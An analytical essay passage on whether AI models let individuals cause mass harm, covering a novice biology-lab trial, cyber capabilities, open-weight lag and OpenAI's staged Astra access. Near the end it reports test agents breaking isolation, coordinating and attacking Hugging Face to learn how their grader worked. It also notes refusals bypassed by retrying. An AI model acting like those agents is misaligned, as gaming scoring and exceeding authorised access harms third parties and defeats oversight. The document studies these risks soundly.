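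### A trial with novices

The third premise is the best tested. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest public randomized trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with does not cause disease.

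Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. The other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

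The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results favored AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

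After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success in a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74, a moderate hindrance, and 2.62, more than a doubling.

The participants' records help explain why the effect was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals for assembling DNA. As a result, people in the AI group asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced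 that it would have helped.

### How reassuring the result is

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference.

In the internet group, about one novice in fifteen finished the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. If 8,200 would-be attackers did equally well, around 540 would finish. They would first need a laboratory and the right supplies, which Hong and colleagues provided, and a dangerous pathogen might be much harder to make than a harmless virus. Students who turn up for 39 sessions are probably more persistent than the typical violent loner. Still, some novices succeeded without expert coaching, so the obstacles outside the laboratory may protect people more than the difficulty of the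 work inside it.

Anthropic's estimate was higher. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and that this led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. The interval that Hong and colleagues found includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two estimates may measure different things, since performance can improve much more on written tasks than in laboratory work. Amodei also doesn't give the starting likelihood, so even after tripling it could still be tiny.

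How much a given multiplier raises the chance of an attack depends on how likely an attack already is. Suppose that without AI, the expected number of successful attacks over some period is 0.1, which gives about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. If the estimates from the trial applied to the whole process of making and using a weapon, an uplift of 1.4 would raise that chance to about 13 percent, and the two ends of the interval would give 7 percent and 23 percent. If the expected number were already 3, an uplift of 1.4 would only raise the chance from 95 to about 98.5 percent. AI assistance therefore matters most where an attack is possible but still unlikely, as is probably true of biological weapons now.

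The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Amodei thinks most skeptics go wrong by overlooking this kind of progress. He says they argued in 2023 that everything a model could tell people was already on Google, and later that models could supply theory but could not help anyone through the whole process. By January 2026 he believed models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through producing a biological weapon.

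A trial of old models can't show the most that new ones can do, and some of the failures that Hong and colleagues recorded look temporary. For example, a model that didn't invent DNA sequences would have helped the participants considerably. But better models won't necessarily improve results in the laboratory. In mid-2025, leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet novices who used them were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices who didn't. Repeating the trial with current models would teach both skeptics and alarmed observers a lot, especially if it included AI agents that can plan the work and watch it through a camera.

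### Whether anyone would follow through

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has seldom heard, is that unskilled people might not want to carry out a biological attack even if AI made one possible for them. The attacker could easily infect himself, and disease is hard to aim at a particular enemy. It also does not suit the military fantasies that attract many violent people. The work would take months even with good guidance, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

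Amodei calls killers' lack of interest in biological weapons "very flimsy protection". Killers imitate one another, and their methods go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, though no new technology caused the change. Interest in biological weapons could grow in the same way, which fits Bostrom's suggestion that an attack becomes more likely once everybody knows it is possible. Amodei also points out that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were.

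He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he claims that small chances across millions of people and several years add up to a serious risk. That inference is reasonable if each person's chance is not too small. As with easy nukes, that chance cannot be estimated from the size of the population alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are skeptical for other reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect its effects to unfold over decades because people and organizations are slow to adopt new methods. They also think the main defenses against misuse should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a swindler, but an email provider can filter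 out fraud whoever wrote it.

Applied to biology, this advice would favor screening DNA orders and cleaning indoor air, which would help even against attackers who never use AI. The advice is good but limited, and the point about slow adoption is less reassuring here. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly for reasons that hardly affect a criminal, such as having to satisfy regulators and retrain staff. If a single attack could kill millions, how soon the first few dangerous people learn to use AI well matters more than how soon the average company does, and they may learn long before it.

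### Cyberattacks

Attacks on computers come much closer to easy nukes in one respect, because the attacker needs no rare materials or laboratory and can deliver the attack over the internet. Skill is therefore the main obstacle, and computer skills are the kind that AI models can most readily supply. Bostrom also acknowledges that far more people would be willing to hack a city's computers than to destroy the city.

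AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, including large-scale espionage on behalf of states, and Amodei expects AI to become the main way people carry out cyberattacks. He still worries more about biological attacks. He argues that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people on a comparable scale, and that defenders may be able to keep up with enough investment.

In Bostrom's terms, the attacks are easy but each does little damage. If each attack killed a thousand people, it would take 1.23 million successful attacks to reach the death toll that counts as devastation. The economic threshold may be a more realistic concern, but people can usually repair software in days or weeks. An economic collapse long enough to count would require attacks year after year, or a chain of failures in the kind of fragile economy Manheim describes.

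### When the software does the work

Much of the case that individuals are unlikely to cause mass destruction depends on human weaknesses such as impatience, clumsiness and second thoughts. Software that carried out a long task by itself would make those weaknesses matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some people will deliberately give advanced AI harmful goals. Someone tried this with a program called ChaosGPT soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. A person who did this with a much more capable system would belong to the apocalyptic residual, but might need to stay determined for only a few minutes.

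An AI system might also act destructively without anyone intending it. Amodei gives the example of a model that takes moral ideas from its training to an extreme and concludes that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals. He considers such outcomes a real risk, but rejects the claim that they are inevitable, or that theory alone shows them to be probable.

Bostrom's reasoning about large numbers would not apply to such systems, because copies of one model are not independent. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a model has a destructive tendency, and its developer runs a million identical copies. The expected number of dangerous copies is 1,000, the same as for a million unrelated people who each had that chance. But about 1,000 of the people would almost certainly be dangerous, while there would be a 99.9 percent chance that none of the copies are dangerous and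 a 0.1 percent chance that all of them are.

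## Whether access to AI can be controlled

In the easy-nukes story, the government can't confiscate the ingredients because every house contains glass, metal and a battery. Running a powerful AI model, by contrast, takes capable computers and a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model. Training a leading model costs far more than a private person could pay, so who can use it depends mostly on what the developer does with the file.

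### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model is one whose weights stay on the developer's servers, so customers use it by sending requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, block some of them, ban customers, repair its safeguards, or withdraw the model. Bostrom prefers a similar arrangement for synthetic DNA, with a few closely monitored suppliers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the government. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or recall the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. The Chinese model DeepSeek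 V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and AISI's testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

A hosted model empowers people who can get an account and get past the safeguards, and the developer can shrink that group after release. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which empowers everyone who can run it.

Persistence also helps an attacker less against a hosted model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its new model, Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. If each request succeeded or failed independently at these rates, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, and over 99 percent from Sol. But each attempt would also give OpenAI an opportunity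 to notice and close the account, whereas a person running an open-weight model at home can keep trying without anyone knowing.

The hardware needed to run large open models is scarcer than the models themselves. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialized chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download the weights therefore can't run them. Models that fit on a single chip are considerably weaker.

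This barrier is lower than it looks because people can rent computers. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in WIRED, describes tests in which AI models tried to break into simulated company networks. Each attempt with a DeepSeek model cost $2 or $3 in processing. A company that rents out computers could watch for misuse, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research organization, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

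AI model weights spread far more easily than uranium because copying a file costs almost nothing. But the computing power needed to run the best models is still harder to get than the glass in the easy nukes thought experiment.

### How far open models lag behind

So far, the most capable models have usually been closed, which means their developers keep the weights private. A dangerous ability therefore tends to appear first in a model whose developer can still control access. In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made a similar estimate in September from data on the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

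| Abilities compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, October 2025 | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| Overall, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months |
| Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
| Cyber, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cyber, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

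These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag had shortened, but Epoch AI's later estimate is no shorter. Epoch AI used different tests and a newer open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so its estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown either. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But this projection is uncertain because the data series is short, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy for open models.

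AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also built a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this network as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

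The lag also depends on how hard the task is. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to develop exploits, which are working methods for attacking software flaws. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, although its safeguards did not stop it from helping. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

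The gap was much smaller in the simulated break-ins that Mediafax describes. DeepSeek's model completed 73 percent of the objectives, compared with about 81 percent for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers. In the harder of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. A restricted model might therefore be of little extra help in breaking into an ordinary company, though it would help much more in finding new flaws in a well-defended browser.

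### What a few months can buy

A lag before open-weight models catch up gives defenders time to prepare while developers still control the most capable models. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find security flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. If users install the fixes before open-weight models can find the same flaws, attackers can no longer exploit them.

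But a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Not long after GLM-5.2's release in June, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep had said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to matching Anthropic's restricted model Mythos at producing exploits. Epoch AI's result doesn't contradict him, because a flaw is easier to exploit once someone has published the repair. But it does mean that defenders can lose some of their head start if they are slow to get fixes to users.

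In the earlier example, a technique carried a 2 percent monthly risk of catastrophe, and the total risk over the ten months before a defense was ready was about 18 percent. If attackers got the technique four months late, six dangerous months would remain and the total risk would fall to about 11 percent. A seven-month delay would reduce it to about 6 percent. These figures hold only if nobody misuses the restricted model in the meantime and defenders start on the first day.

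A lag of a few months would help much less against a disease. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but fitting buildings with better air filters would take years. AISI also warns that its results cover only cyber abilities, so we can't use them to estimate the lag in biology.

A lag between closed and open models also only delays access. If open models stayed six months behind forever, they would still reach every level that closed models reach. Whether the world has a Type-1 vulnerability depends on what people can do with the models they have, not on whether somebody else has a better one. A lasting solution requires either defenses that are ready in time or an agreement that nobody will release models beyond a certain level.

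### Arguments over restricting access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, favor keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. They warn that if capable AI hackers and virologists became widespread, it would be easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Their strategy has three parts:

- Deterrence between states. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
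- Nonproliferation, which means keeping AI abilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue actors.
- Competitiveness, which means that states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

The deterrence part addresses a Type-2a danger, because states have something to lose. It would not restrain the apocalyptic residual, so stopping those people depends on nonproliferation.

Uranium can't be copied, which greatly helps nuclear nonproliferation. A country that gives uranium away has less of it, and every new bomb needs more, whereas one published copy of a model's weights can supply the whole world. The policy would therefore have to cover every developer able to build a dangerous model. SC Media reports that Anthropic expects many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. If ten developers had such a model and each independently had a 10 percent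 chance of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it can happen even if every developer means well.

Several leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so American rules alone could not stop their release. Even in the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

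AISI acknowledges that open models have considerable benefits. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and no company can alter or discontinue it. AISI also uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argues that open models help organizations defend against cyberattacks. In July 2026, his company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into it, and he thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. One critic calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

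Both could be right about different organizations. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, while most hospitals would have to wait for a commercial product. Delangue's argument is also much stronger for software than for biology. Good models could help thousands of programmers find and repair many software flaws, but they would not enable the same number of amateur biologists to vaccinate a city.

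The other main objection to restriction is that it concentrates power in whoever decides on access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to 13 large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, a paper compared these firms with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not get the model. The 13 firms disclosed about 120 percent more security flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain falls to about 40 percent when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, so they may already have differed from the rest.

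If the gain is even partly real, Anthropic, a private company, decided which firms would be better protected, and only one of them was a bank. Other companies also benefited somewhat, because independent researchers who had been looking for flaws in the 13 firms' software moved on to theirs. Critics of restricted access can fairly question Anthropic's right to make that choice. Publishing the model's weights would have taken the choice away from Anthropic, but it would also have given the model to every criminal who could rent enough chips. Public rules about who qualifies for access would address much of the objection without releasing the model to everyone.

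### How OpenAI staged access to Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI says this means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a single web page.

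OpenAI decided to release Astra widely but withhold the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Ordinary customers would get a version that refuses dangerous requests, with stricter limits on accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI would first give the full abilities to a small group of testers, then widen access through Daybreak, its program for security professionals.

Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes Daybreak's two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general models for work such as reviewing code and analyzing malicious software. Daybreak Red offers specially trained models for developing exploits and staging authorized attacks. Members of both tiers must prove their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and make legal declarations.

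The tiers differ greatly in how many advanced cyber requests their models complete. In an OpenAI test of the previous generation of models, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent under ordinary safeguards and 2 percent under Daybreak Blue, while the specialized model in Daybreak Red completed 95 percent. In another test, of the next generation, Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

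With Daybreak, OpenAI is deciding how many people its technology empowers. It says there are "thousands" of participants. If 10,000 people had access and one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about a 1 percent chance that the group included even one such person. Ordinary crime is a more realistic worry. If one participant in a thousand were willing to misuse the model for profit, OpenAI would have about ten such people to catch. Vetting should lower both figures, but criminals could raise them by stealing accounts. OpenAI also says that some groups are trying to "distill" its models, or train a cheaper model to imitate their answers.

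Some of the security researchers whom the program is meant to help complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The refusals in OpenAI's own tests support this complaint. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with more legitimate work at first than it ultimately intends.

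OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. That could tempt it to approve too many customers, or to exaggerate the danger of models that anyone can download for free.

Still, starting with a small group was reasonable because OpenAI could widen access if the limit proved too cautious. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, with plans to include the rest within weeks, and immediately gave all of them access to the previous specialized model. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights in September and then found the release too dangerous, it could not have undone the release. But staged access can only delay the spread of abilities that other developers are about to publish.

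### When nobody intends the harm

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people at the destructive extreme of human motives. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, can cause harm even when no one has such motives. The clearest example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could turn known software flaws into exploits, and had reduced some of their usual refusals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the test in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a system they all used for installing software. Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking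 for ways to cheat.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the program that scored their answers worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but carried it out anyway.

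METR's account has some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise.

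No malicious user took part in this attack, and the agents' objective, a passing score on a test, is not among the six motives on Bostrom's list. More than half of the agents on the message board joined, so they were not a tiny minority, and they recruited and instructed one another rather than acting independently. We therefore can't predict how often agents will carry out attacks like this from an estimate of how many people would destroy a city.

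Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI. The company needed to isolate and monitor its own systems better. OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model as separate pathways to severe harm. If such an incident led to devastation, it would be closest to Bostrom's accidental type (Type-0).

Large numbers still matter on this route, but of runs rather than people. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting systems outside its authorized scope in 99.93 percent of tests without special instructions, compared with 94.49 percent for its predecessor. In 20,000 runs, those rates would mean about 14 violations instead of about 1,100. Even 14 could be too many if one is enough to do serious damage, and the actual number could be far higher if agents influence one another, as they did in July.

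OpenAI also built simulated tests that offered agents a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never tried. This is encouraging, although a company's tests of its own model can't cover every situation the model will meet.

OpenAI can monitor the agents it hosts and stop one that exceeds its authority. Someone who runs an open-weight agent has to do this themselves, and may not know how or may not bother. They could cause harm without meaning to, like the student who tries the easy-nukes recipe because he thinks it is a hoax, though they might only have wanted the agent to pass a test.
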